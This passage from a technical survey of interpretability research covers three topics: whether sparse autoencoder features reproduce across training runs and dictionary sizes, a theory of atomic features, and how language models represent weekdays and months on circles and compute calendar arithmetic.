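If a model had one true list of features and SAEs found it, two training runs should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

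The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired them. They used a standard algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

For Pythia 160M, a small open model, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents had only 42% of their latents in common. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, dictionaries of 131,072 latents had 30% in common. Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of latents unique to one dictionary. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the others.

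Many of these one-off latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it fires. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary had a directional similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments inside longer words. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that a latent is one of the model's features, because another training run might not produce that latent.

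The amount of disagreement depends on the design. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, and Leask and colleagues report 94% between dictionaries of equal size. Those SAEs were smaller and used a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirm that SAEs trained with a penalty are more stable than those that keep the K largest strengths. They also find that agreement improves with longer training and falls as the dictionary grows. The fall with size counts against the conjecture of an idealised set, under which larger dictionaries should converge. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the activations, and that others are possible.

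Later research makes the disagreement look less arbitrary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independent run. Stable latents accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Individual unstable latents contributed little, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

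The unstable latents still reflected something in the model. Different runs found the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them along different directions. In the simplest case, the activations fill a plane without favouring any direction in it. One run may describe the plane with north and east, and another with north-east and south-east. No latent in the first run then closely matches one in the second, even though both runs found the same plane. Curved structures could have a similar effect.

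*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that SAEs can behave alike without having the same latents. Good performance therefore does not show whether two dictionaries match.

### The atomic theory

The strongest defence of real, fine-grained features is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026). It starts from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model has a fixed set of M directions, called atoms, and every vector it produces is an exact weighted sum of at most K of them. It must also be possible to work out the weights from the vector alone. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and provide checks of the results in the proof language Lean.

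The postulate implies that the atoms are unique, provided they combine freely enough. No other dictionary of any size can then describe every vector exactly with fewer than K directions at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K for some vectors.

The theorem does not cover the blue-square example, where nine fused latents describe every input with one latent instead of two. Its "freely enough" condition requires strengths to vary, and in the example they are fixed, so the example does not refute the theorem. If blue had strength 0.3 and square 0.9, a fused direction with equal parts of each would no longer fit. Varying strengths also mattered in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, where they turned complete absorption into partial absorption. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether strengths vary independently inside real models.

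Real dictionaries are far smaller than any full list of atoms, so the theory also has to explain what an undersized SAE learns. Peng and colleagues propose a "recovery principle", under which a dictionary recovers more atoms as it grows, starting with those most common in the training data. They illustrate it with a person who sees a tree by a pavement every day and is allowed only a few words. One word for "tree by a pavement" would save effort on most days. But describing a tree standing alone would then require another word to cancel the pavement, so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would work better.

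The formal guarantee is weak because it covers an atom only if that atom is more common, by some constant factor, than all the atoms too rare to fit in the dictionary combined. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. SAEs recovered many more than this in simulations. The principle also assumes that researchers allow the right number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real model.

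Absorption needs separate treatment because the basic principle assumes that any two atoms sometimes appear apart, and "short" never appears without "starts with S". A further theorem covers such families, but it guarantees only that, for each atom, some latent fires where that atom is present, and the latent's direction may still differ from the atom's. The theorem also assumes that a child feature can be stronger than its parent. Absorption works by subtracting the child's strength from the parent's, so if the child is at 2 and the parent at 1, the result is negative, and a latent's activation can't be negative. In the toy experiment with complete absorption, parent and child always had equal strength, so the result was never negative.

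The theory makes three predictions that go against the usual picture of splitting:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
- Dictionaries that researchers train on different texts should share the latents for features common in both.
- A large enough dictionary should contain both general and specific latents, so a general latent that vanishes as the dictionary grows should eventually return.

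### Persistence from 512 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Such a model turns a whole text into one vector, which a search engine can use to find similar texts. The researchers embedded about 90 million texts and trained SAEs in nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

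The first prediction held up well for dictionaries of 4,096 latents. In the Gemini model 72.6% of the directions had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries, and in the Nemotron model 69.4% did. The share was lower in some other sizes. The researchers also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs from new seeds, which makes it possible to compare the effect of size with that of chance:

| Latents in the dictionary | Matched after retraining at the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
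|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 latents, retraining with a new seed loses almost as many latents as changing the dictionary size, so most of the instability at that size has little to do with splitting. At 512 latents, the seed hardly matters and size accounts for most of the loss, as one would expect if very small dictionaries mix several features in one latent. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement between seeds falls as dictionaries grow. This fits the recovery principle if the extra latents in large dictionaries track rarer features that an SAE finds less reliably. In these models, the more common latents were more likely to persist.

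The threshold of 0.7 is slightly lenient, because a latent that fuses two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each. "The in physics" could therefore pass as a match for "the". Peng and colleagues also compared latents by when and how strongly they fire, a test that is harder for a narrow latent to pass. By that measure, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted from the 4,096 size.

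For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across any two collections. As a baseline they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and usually almost none did. Eight of the ten pairs of collections shared some texts, which probably raised the upper end of the SAE range, but the baseline had the same advantage, so the contrast still counts in favour of SAEs.

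The researchers tested the third prediction on three known hierarchies: the first one and two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they picked the latent that identified it best on half the data and scored that latent on the other half. At every level, from general to specific, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

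The clearest case of a parent latent disappearing and returning involves the letter A. In the 512-latent Gemini dictionary, one latent detected at least 88% of the words in each of the groups beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the best "a" latent detected only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words, because separate latents had taken over these groups. In the largest dictionary, a general latent again detected at least 93% of each group, and the separate latents were also present.

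Peng and colleagues use pets to explain the pattern. If an SAE has only one latent for the subject, it learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on every pet. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. They call the mixtures molecules. On this account, the narrow latents in a mid-sized dictionary do fuse concepts, as the critics say, but a large enough dictionary separates those concepts again.

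The smaller dictionaries could use only 32 latents at a time, while the largest could use 128. In a control experiment, the researchers allowed 128 in every dictionary, and the dip for the letter A disappeared. In this case, the general latent had vanished mainly because of the sparsity setting rather than the total number of latents. This supports the central claim of the artefact explanation, at least for splits in which the general latent disappears.

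Peng and colleagues expect larger dictionaries with looser sparsity to separate most molecules, but Chanin and colleagues' results give a reason for caution. In Gemma Scope, SAEs with more active latents detected more of the words that started with a given letter, but they also fired on more words that didn't. No setting performed as well as the linear probes.

The large dictionaries also contain hierarchies that Peng and colleagues did not choose beforehand. They looked for latents that fire mostly when a broader latent does, and extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from the largest Gemini dictionary, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Such pairs can be spurious. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for times and days that seemed to be the parent of a latent for Republicans and Democrats only because it was weakly active on the same words. Peng and colleagues ignore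 very weak activity and exclude parents that fire nearly everywhere, which should remove many false pairs but cannot guarantee that the latents in each remaining pair are related in meaning.

The results are weaker evidence about language models that generate text. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole passage, and its designers train it to place related texts close together. This may lead it to build vectors by adding up topics, as the postulate requires. Bricken and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues studied activation vectors that belong to single tokens and help to predict the next one. So the tests do not show whether the hundred latents for "the" are molecules, or whether the three base64 latents would persist. Peng and colleagues also did not test how the latents affect a model's output, and they suggest activations inside language models as a natural next place to test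 the theory.

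## The discovery of circles for weekdays and months

Researchers who disagree about feature splitting mostly assume that each feature is a single direction, and argue about which directions are right. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and used SAEs to search for features that need at least two dimensions. They found that two language models place the days of the week on a circle in calendar order, and the months of the year on another.

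The paper later took a more precise title, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A circle lies in a plane, and each coordinate in that plane is a linear function of the activation vector, so the circles contradict only the narrower claim that every concept has a single direction.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Any two one-dimensional features can be combined into a pair of numbers, so a pair of numbers is not necessarily a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if it combines such features in one of two ways.

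A *separable* feature consists of parts that vary independently. Their example is a place's latitude and longitude, which occur together but which they treat as independent. A *mixture* consists of parts that are never active together, such as a feature for each language a text might be in. A feature is irreducible if no rotation of the axes or shift of the origin makes it separable or a mixture.

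Formally, take a feature f, rotate and shift it, and split its coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is separable if some choice of rotation gives

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

where p is the probability of finding the feature at a given point. It is a mixture if some choice gives

p(a, b) = w p₁(a, b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

where w is above zero, p₁ and p₂ never overlap, and b is always zero under p₁. In two dimensions this means that a share w of the points lies exactly on a line.

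Real activations are noisy and never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores:

separability index: S(f) = min I(a; b)

mixture index: M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits that one group of coordinates gives about the other. S, the "separability index", is the lowest value of I(a; b) over all rotations, so despite its name, a high S means that no rotation makes the parts independent. In two dimensions, M is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band around a straight line. The constant ε controls the thickness of the band and was 0.1 when ranking clusters. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

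A simple test case is seven equally common days at the corners of a regular heptagon. Identifying the day takes log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. Even at the rotation that makes the two coordinates least dependent, one gives 1.95 bits of information about the other, so S is high. For points spread evenly over a square grid, S would be zero. The best line passes through two of the seven corners, so M is about 0.29. Under a literal reading of the definition, these seven exact points would be a mixture, because that line holds two sevenths of the probability. So in practice irreducibility is a matter of degree, and Engels and colleagues concede that the degree is "possibly subjective".

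Both scores describe where the points lie, not what the model does with them. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on whether the model could still do a task if it processed the parts separately. They rejected it as their main definition because it requires choosing a set of prompts, which would have ruled out an unsupervised search.

They also revised the idea of superposition to allow features with more than one dimension. In their version, an activation vector is a sum V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, where each f is a short list of numbers and each V is a small set of directions. They proved that the number of nearly perpendicular sets still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the activation vector, but in their lower bound the exponent for planes is only a quarter of that for single directions. They therefore expect models to use extra dimensions only for concepts that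 need them.

### Why one circle occupies many latents

An SAE can only represent a circle in pieces, and the sparsity penalty rewards it for using many of them.

Suppose the latents' directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with an angle φ between neighbours. The points on the circle that need the most total activation to reconstruct lie midway between two neighbouring directions. Each of those two latents must have an activation of 1/(2 cos(φ/2)), for a total of 1/cos(φ/2).

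| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Cosine similarity of neighbours | Highest total strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 90° | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.92 | 1.02 |

Every row allows perfect reconstruction, but extra latents lower the penalty. They also bring neighbouring directions closer together, which raises their cosine similarity.

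Engels and colleagues saw this happen when they trained tiny SAEs on points from a single circle. An SAE with two latents had to use both on every point. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle and only some latents fired on each point. When they retrained from another random seed, the ten directions ended up in different places, since a circle has no preferred starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues later found the same kind of difference between runs in language models.

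A group of latents with similar directions may therefore come from one multi-dimensional feature. If a dictionary had only two latents for a circle, their directions might not be similar, but they would tend to fire on the same tokens. The researchers also tried grouping latents by how often they fire together. One of them reported, in the discussion under the post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, that only grouping by similar direction produced interesting clusters.

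### The clustering search

The search has four steps:

1. Group latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity.
2. Pass text through the model and the SAE, and rebuild each activation vector from the latents of one group alone, skipping tokens on which none of them fires.
3. Reduce the rebuilt vectors to a few dimensions with principal component analysis.
4. Plot the result and look for a shape, or compute the two scores.

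Step 2 matters because the full activation vector for "Monday" also contains everything else the model has extracted from the text. A commenter under the same post checked the weekday latents in GPT-2 and found that their decoder directions alone give the right order, but much less clearly than the rebuilt vectors. Many of these latents fire on several days with different strengths, so their combined activity carries much of the circle.

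Engels and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data containing two circles in perpendicular planes. It recovered both almost exactly, and they write that this encouraged them to apply it to language models.

For GPT-2 Small, Engels and colleagues used a public dictionary of about 25,000 latents for layer 7, which Joseph Bloom had trained. They divided the latents into 1,000 clusters and looked at plots of the roughly 500 clusters whose latents had the most similar directions. Three clusters contained circles: days of the week, months of the year, and years of the 20th century. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures overall strength, which sets the circle's radius, so they suggest that the full shape is closer to a cone.

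They trained their own dictionaries of 65,536 latents each for the open model Mistral 7B. Their first clustering method could not easily handle that many, so they linked each latent in the layer 8 dictionary to its two most similar neighbours, cut links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting clusters. They again found circles for days and months, but no other shape that was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

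The Mistral circles included some words that the researchers had not asked about. "Weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons fall among the months, with "winter" between December and January. These positions make sense in hindsight, but a researcher who trained a probe on the seven day names would have had no reason to ask where "weekend" belonged.

### Eight clusters that scored higher than the weekdays

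Engels and colleagues picked out the circles by eye and found afterwards that these clusters scored well. They ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M), averaging each index over several planes, and the clusters for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. If the ranks were random, three given clusters would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, so the scores do detect something about these shapes. A researcher who went through the plots in ranked order would have seen all three circles within the first 28.

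That researcher would also have passed 25 other clusters, eight of them before the weekdays. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues plot the 11 highest-ranked clusters and report clear patterns in all of them when each point is coloured by its token. Besides the weekdays, they discuss one cluster for "such" and one for "B". In both, the points also group to some extent by the next token. Engels and colleagues tentatively suggest that this supports an idea from work on toy models, that a network's activations represent its predictions of what will follow. These clusters may be as real as the circles, but they are harder to picture, and few later accounts of the paper would have reason to mention them.

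The ranking also depends on how one combines the two indices. When each cluster was ranked by the better of its two index ranks, days came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th. The scores can shorten a search, but a person still has to decide which shapes are worth reporting.

That person needs to know the calendar. Seven groups of points in a ring are striking because the groups follow the order of the weekdays. If the points were word fragments in an order nobody had named, the plot could be just as structured and attract no attention. One of the researchers later listed a dozen GPT-2 clusters that had seemed possibly interesting. Besides the three circles, the list included numbers arranged by value, amounts of money, and contrasts between "up" and "down", "left" and "right", and Republicans and Democrats. People already use all of these orderings and contrasts.

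Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), the post under which that discussion took place, calls this a streetlight effect, because circles fit on a flat screen and researchers already knew from earlier work to look for them. The post infers that such structure is probably widespread and that researchers have noticed only the easiest cases. The selection effect is real, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the number of shapes people recognise is poor evidence of how many exist. Selection also doesn't make the weekday circle less real, since no one arranged the points in order.

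### Calendar arithmetic in three models

To test whether a circle in the activations affects what a model does, Engels and colleagues chose questions that a circle would help answer, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Combining seven starting days with durations of one to seven days gave 49 weekday prompts, and combining twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months gave 144 month prompts. They took the highest-scoring valid day or month as the model's answer.

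| Model | Weekday prompts correct (of 49) | Month prompts correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has circular representations of weekdays and months but does no better than chance at arithmetic with them, so a model can have a circular representation without being able to do the arithmetic that seems to suit it. Llama and Mistral do much better, but both fail at the same kind of sum in mathematical notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), where one subtracts 7 from any total of 7 or more.

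Of Mistral's 18 wrong answers about weekdays, 13 were exactly one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong answers about months were one month too early. It also failed every question that asked which day is seven days from a given day, where the answer is the starting day. These near misses suggest that the model uses the order of the days, but they don't show that it uses a circle, since miscounting along a list would produce similar errors.

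### Moving a day around the circle

In a stronger test, Engels and colleagues changed a day's position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models were answering.

They took the activation vectors at the token for the starting day and kept the five principal components along which these varied most. They then numbered the days from 0 to 6 and fitted a linear map from the five components to the points

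circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α is the number of the day. Monday is at (1, 0), for example, and Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43). For months they divided by 12 instead of 7.

To change Monday into Thursday, they set the position on the fitted circle to Thursday's point. They replaced the rest of the activation vector at that token with its average over all the prompts, so that the model couldn't recover the original day from it. If the model uses the circle to represent the day, the answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Saturday. They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a negative number means the model now favours the new answer. They tried all six other days for each weekday prompt and all eleven other months for each month prompt, for a total of 294 weekday edits and 1,584 month edits.

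In the early layers, the edit worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five components with those from such a prompt. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt, so edits to the original token in later layers come too late.

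Engels and colleagues then tried points all over the plane in layer 5 of Mistral, including some well inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as one would expect if the model determines the day from the point's direction.

These experiments show that two numbers are enough to specify which day the model is working with. They are weaker evidence that the model arranges the days in a circle, because the researchers fitted the map to a circle using the calendar order as labels. With five components and only seven days, such a map could produce a circle from points that do not quite form one.

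This objection only partly applies to the plane from the SAE search, which Engels and colleagues found without using day labels. They projected the activation vectors from the arithmetic prompts onto this plane, which came from the weekday cluster in layer 8 of Mistral, and the days again formed a circle. They still needed labels to match angles to days, but the plane itself was fixed.

Both methods were set up on layer 8, where edits in the SAE plane did slightly worse than the map fitted directly to that layer, with an average logit difference of −2.01 against −2.58. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane did better. It gave −2.32, a gap that makes the new answer about ten times as likely as the original. The fitted map gave 0.029, which makes the two answers about equally likely.

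Engels and colleagues think this may mean the SAE found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. A simpler possible explanation is the difference in training data. They fitted the ordinary map to 49 similar prompts, so it may have relied on details peculiar to that layer and task, whereas the SAE learned from more than a billion tokens of varied text. A supervised method with as much varied data might transfer equally well. The comparison also covers only one task in one model. This is still one of the better results for SAEs here, because the plane was found without labels and then tested on a task that played no part in the search.

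The answer to each sum was harder to locate because the activation vectors at the last token show no obvious circle in their main components. The researchers removed, step by step, whatever they could explain with simple functions of the starting day and the duration, then looked for patterns in what was left. They found circles for the computed day and month as well. But someone has to propose each function, so this technique depends on human guesses, unlike the clustering.

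*Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, an MIT thesis that covers this work, describes it as the first definitive evidence of multi-dimensional features with a causal role. This description is reasonable for the claim that the plane controls the answer. The original paper is more cautious about the wider theory, calling its evidence for the revised form of superposition preliminary.

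It is also unclear whether positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that adding "very late" to a day moves that day's point in Mistral towards the next day's, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that the model has seven separate states and no continuous ring.

### How far earlier work had pointed to circles

In 2022, Liu and colleagues had already found circles in small neural networks trained only to do modular addition. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network adds two numbers by combining their angles, much as one moves the hand of a clock. Weekday arithmetic is addition modulo 7, so anyone who knew these results had reason to wonder whether language models also represent weekdays and months as circles.

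Earlier work on language models had also hinted at such structure. Researchers studying how models count upwards found features that respond to numbers with the same last digit, which suggests a cycle of ten. Adam Yedidia showed in 2023 that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark a token's position form a helix, a circle stretched along a line. Bricken and colleagues speculated the same year that some features might be manifolds, and Engels and colleagues describe their own work as closest to that suggestion.

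These precedents influenced the search. The researchers write that modular addition inspired them to include circles in the artificial data on which they tested their method. The modular-addition results also inspired the arithmetic prompts. When the researchers inspected clusters, they looked for known irreducible shapes, such as circles.

Other parts of the search were free of this influence. Bloom had trained and published the GPT-2 dictionary before the researchers used it, and its training loss contains nothing that favours calendars. The clustering used only the directions of the latents. No one supplied a list of weekdays until the plots had shown where to look, and the paper cites no earlier prediction that GPT-2 would have a circle for them. The researchers therefore half-expected the general shape but did not specify in advance which concepts would have it.

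Apollo Research points out that the order of the days was the surprise for the theory of superposition. Words that appear in similar contexts would be expected to have similar directions, but if a model simply places features wherever they interfere least, nothing would put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. One reply to the post argues that the circle is unsurprising given modular addition, because a circle is essentially the only non-trivial way to represent it. This makes the shape easy to justify in hindsight for a model that adds days, but it explains less about GPT-2, which has the circle even though it cannot add days.

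The discovery of the circle was label-free and at least partly unexpected, which are two of the three senses of "unanticipated". It did not meet the third, conceptual novelty, because people have long drawn the week and the year as cycles.

The circles can also be found without an SAE. For Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues did so by collecting activation vectors for the day and month names in their prompts and applying principal component analysis, which showed circles in many layers. Anyone who had thought of checking the weekdays could have done the same with older tools. The SAE search was useful because it drew attention to weekdays among thousands of clusters covering every subject in the training text.

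The clustering produced very few candidate multi-dimensional features, which puzzled the researchers. They inspected about 2,500 clusters in two models and found three clear circles in one and two in the other. They offer four possible reasons: they may have failed to understand some high-scoring clusters, most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or such features may be rare.

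Later work makes it seem less likely that such structures are rare. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that many concepts lie on manifolds. Gupta and colleagues cite reports of structured shapes for numbers, colours, places and times. In several of these reports, researchers chose a concept first and then examined its geometry, so the results don't show that clustering an SAE's latents would have found the same shapes.

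## Where the circles come from and what models do with them

Engels and colleagues showed that several language models place weekdays and months on circles, but did not explain why. They also argued that models use the circles to calculate, and suggested that a position between two days might represent a time between them. In 2026 other researchers traced the shape to how people write about the calendar, and tested the claims about calculation and in-between times.

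### A circle from word counts

Word embedding models, such as word2vec from 2013, are far simpler than language models. They give each word one fixed vector, learned only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derived the month circle from such counts, then found it in embeddings they trained on English Wikipedia.

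The derivation starts from a table with a score for every pair of words:

score = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i, j) measures how often words i and j appear within 16 words of each other, and P(i)P(j) is how often they would by chance. The score is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than by chance.

Training in effect finds the strongest patterns in this table. A pattern is a list of numbers, one for each word, that multiplication by the table stretches or shrinks without otherwise changing. Such a list is called an eigenvector, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. If the list is scaled to length 1, a word's position along the pattern is its number in the list times the square root of the eigenvalue. Patterns with the largest eigenvalues therefore spread the words furthest apart.

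Karkada and colleagues assume that the score for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and February, for example, should score the same as November and December.

A calendar with only four seasons shows why this assumption leads to a circle. Suppose the score is 1 for a season with itself, a for neighbouring seasons and b for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the rows of the table are (1, a, b, a), (a, 1, a, b), (b, a, 1, a) and (a, b, a, 1). Now take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying it by the four rows gives 1 − b, 0, b − 1 and 0, which is the same pattern stretched by 1 − b. The other patterns work in the same way:

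| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue | Value if a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 2a + b | 2.2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − b | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − b | 0.8 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 2a + b | 0.2 |

Principal component analysis subtracts the average, which removes the top pattern because it is the same for every season. The winter–summer and spring–autumn contrasts have equal eigenvalues because the table treats every season alike. With the values in the last column, these two contrasts place the seasons on a circle in calendar order, with winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63).

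The bottom pattern groups winter with summer and spring with autumn. The circle outweighs it when 1 − b is greater than 1 − 2a + b, which simplifies to a > b. The circle is therefore the most visible shape as long as writers mention neighbouring seasons together more often than opposite ones. If they mostly mentioned summer to contrast it with winter, b could exceed a, and the strongest pattern would put those two seasons on the same side. Even a weak bottom pattern has an effect. In the example, it bends the circle into a saddle by raising winter and summer by 0.22 and lowering spring and autumn by the same amount.

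For the twelve months, the patterns are waves around the year. The strongest pair of waves rises and falls once a year and produces the circle. The next pair does so twice and produces a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle.

### How well the counts predict the shape

The month scores in Wikipedia fall roughly exponentially as the interval between months grows, and the shape Karkada and colleagues calculated from them closely matches the word embeddings. It also matches the activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is April". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the analysis on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. The average score for each interval captured 87% of the variation between pairs. In the resulting embeddings, neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart, close to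 the 30 degrees of a perfect circle.

"May" is out of place among the months in word embeddings because it is also a verb. It is also out of place in Gemma when the prompt is just the name of the month, but a prompt that makes the meaning clear largely corrects this. Historical years form an open curve instead of a circle. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that they don't follow the usual pattern.

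Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the circle depends on the months appearing together at all. They set the score of every pair of months to zero, the chance level, and left the rest of the table unchanged. They summarise this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but deleting those sentences would have been a somewhat harsher test, since the sentences also link months to other words.

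With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the circle came back in the correct order, and the similarities between the month vectors closely matched the original scores. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the reverse. Pairs of months account for only 144 entries in the table, too few to disturb a pattern that many seasonal words share. In theory, an embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table would reproduce the zeros too, and the circle would be lost.

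A smaller version of the test supports this explanation. With the scores between months still at zero, the twelve months and just ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of the words that appear in Wikipedia passages, representing 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months they usually accompany. Because "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of one helps the autoencoder reconstruct the other. Overlap between related features can therefore be useful, whereas the usual account of superposition treats it as a drawback. When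 the researchers allowed more dimensions, the month directions moved closer to right angles to one another and the circle disappeared.

These results explain why the days and months appear in order around their circles, which had been a puzzle for the theory of superposition. They also explain how GPT-2 can have both circles without being able to do calendar arithmetic, since a model can acquire a circle just by compressing text in which nearby months tend to appear together.

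A network can also learn a circle because a calculation requires one. Prieto and colleagues point to networks trained only on modular addition, where no two numbers appear together more often than any others, so a circle cannot reflect correlations in the data. They trained a similar network to give the direction from one US city to another, and it learned the cities' map coordinates. Replacing everything except the coordinate directions with averages only lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing the coordinate directions instead lowered it to 22%. The months could form a circle for either reason, so the shape alone does not show whether a language model calculates with it.

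### Six months after August

The natural guess was that language models do calendar arithmetic the way the small networks do, by adding angles. On a circle of twelve months, each month takes up 30 degrees. August, the eighth month, is at 240 degrees, and six months add 180. The total of 420 degrees is the same direction as 60, which is February, so the model would not need to represent 14, the sum of 8 and 6.

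In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does represent 14. It adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converts the total into February. It does the same for weekdays and for hours on a 24-hour clock, using the same mechanism it uses to answer "6+8=".

To locate the addition, the researchers trained a search procedure to find a few directions in the activation vectors that carry a chosen quantity, such as the starting month. They checked the directions by patching, which here means copying the part of the activation vector that lies along them from one prompt into another. If the directions carry the starting month, patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. At the last token of the prompt, patching the starting month worked almost perfectly just before the block of neurons in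 layer 18. After that block, the starting month was much harder to change, and patching along the directions for the answer began to work. Separate searches for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition all pointed to the same layer.

They then patched between calendar questions and sums. If the model treats the total, 14, as a number still to be converted to a month, copying the answer directions from "6+8=" into any question about months should make it say February. At layer 18, it gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. The equivalent patch for weekdays and hours also worked at least 40% of the time.

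Patching in the other direction is even harder to explain with a month circle. The researchers copied the directions from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14. Across all the month questions, it never answered with a month, and it gave the predicted total more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114. The model also distinguished totals of 9 and 21. Both mean September and are the same point on a circle of twelve months, so the model cannot have been using only such a circle at that stage.

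The patches also showed that Llama often computes the correct total even when it answers a month question incorrectly. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching from that question into a sum can produce 30, the correct total. Across the month questions it got wrong, patching gave the correct total 63% of the time. This suggests that the model's main difficulty is converting a large total into a month. Consistent with this, Llama answered every month question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when it was higher.

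The search for directions was supervised, because the researchers specified in advance which quantity to look for. Flexible searches of this kind can find directions that change the output even though the model doesn't normally use them. But the researchers trained the searches on each task separately and never on patches between tasks, so the success of those patches is good evidence for a shared mechanism.

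### The 28 neurons that add

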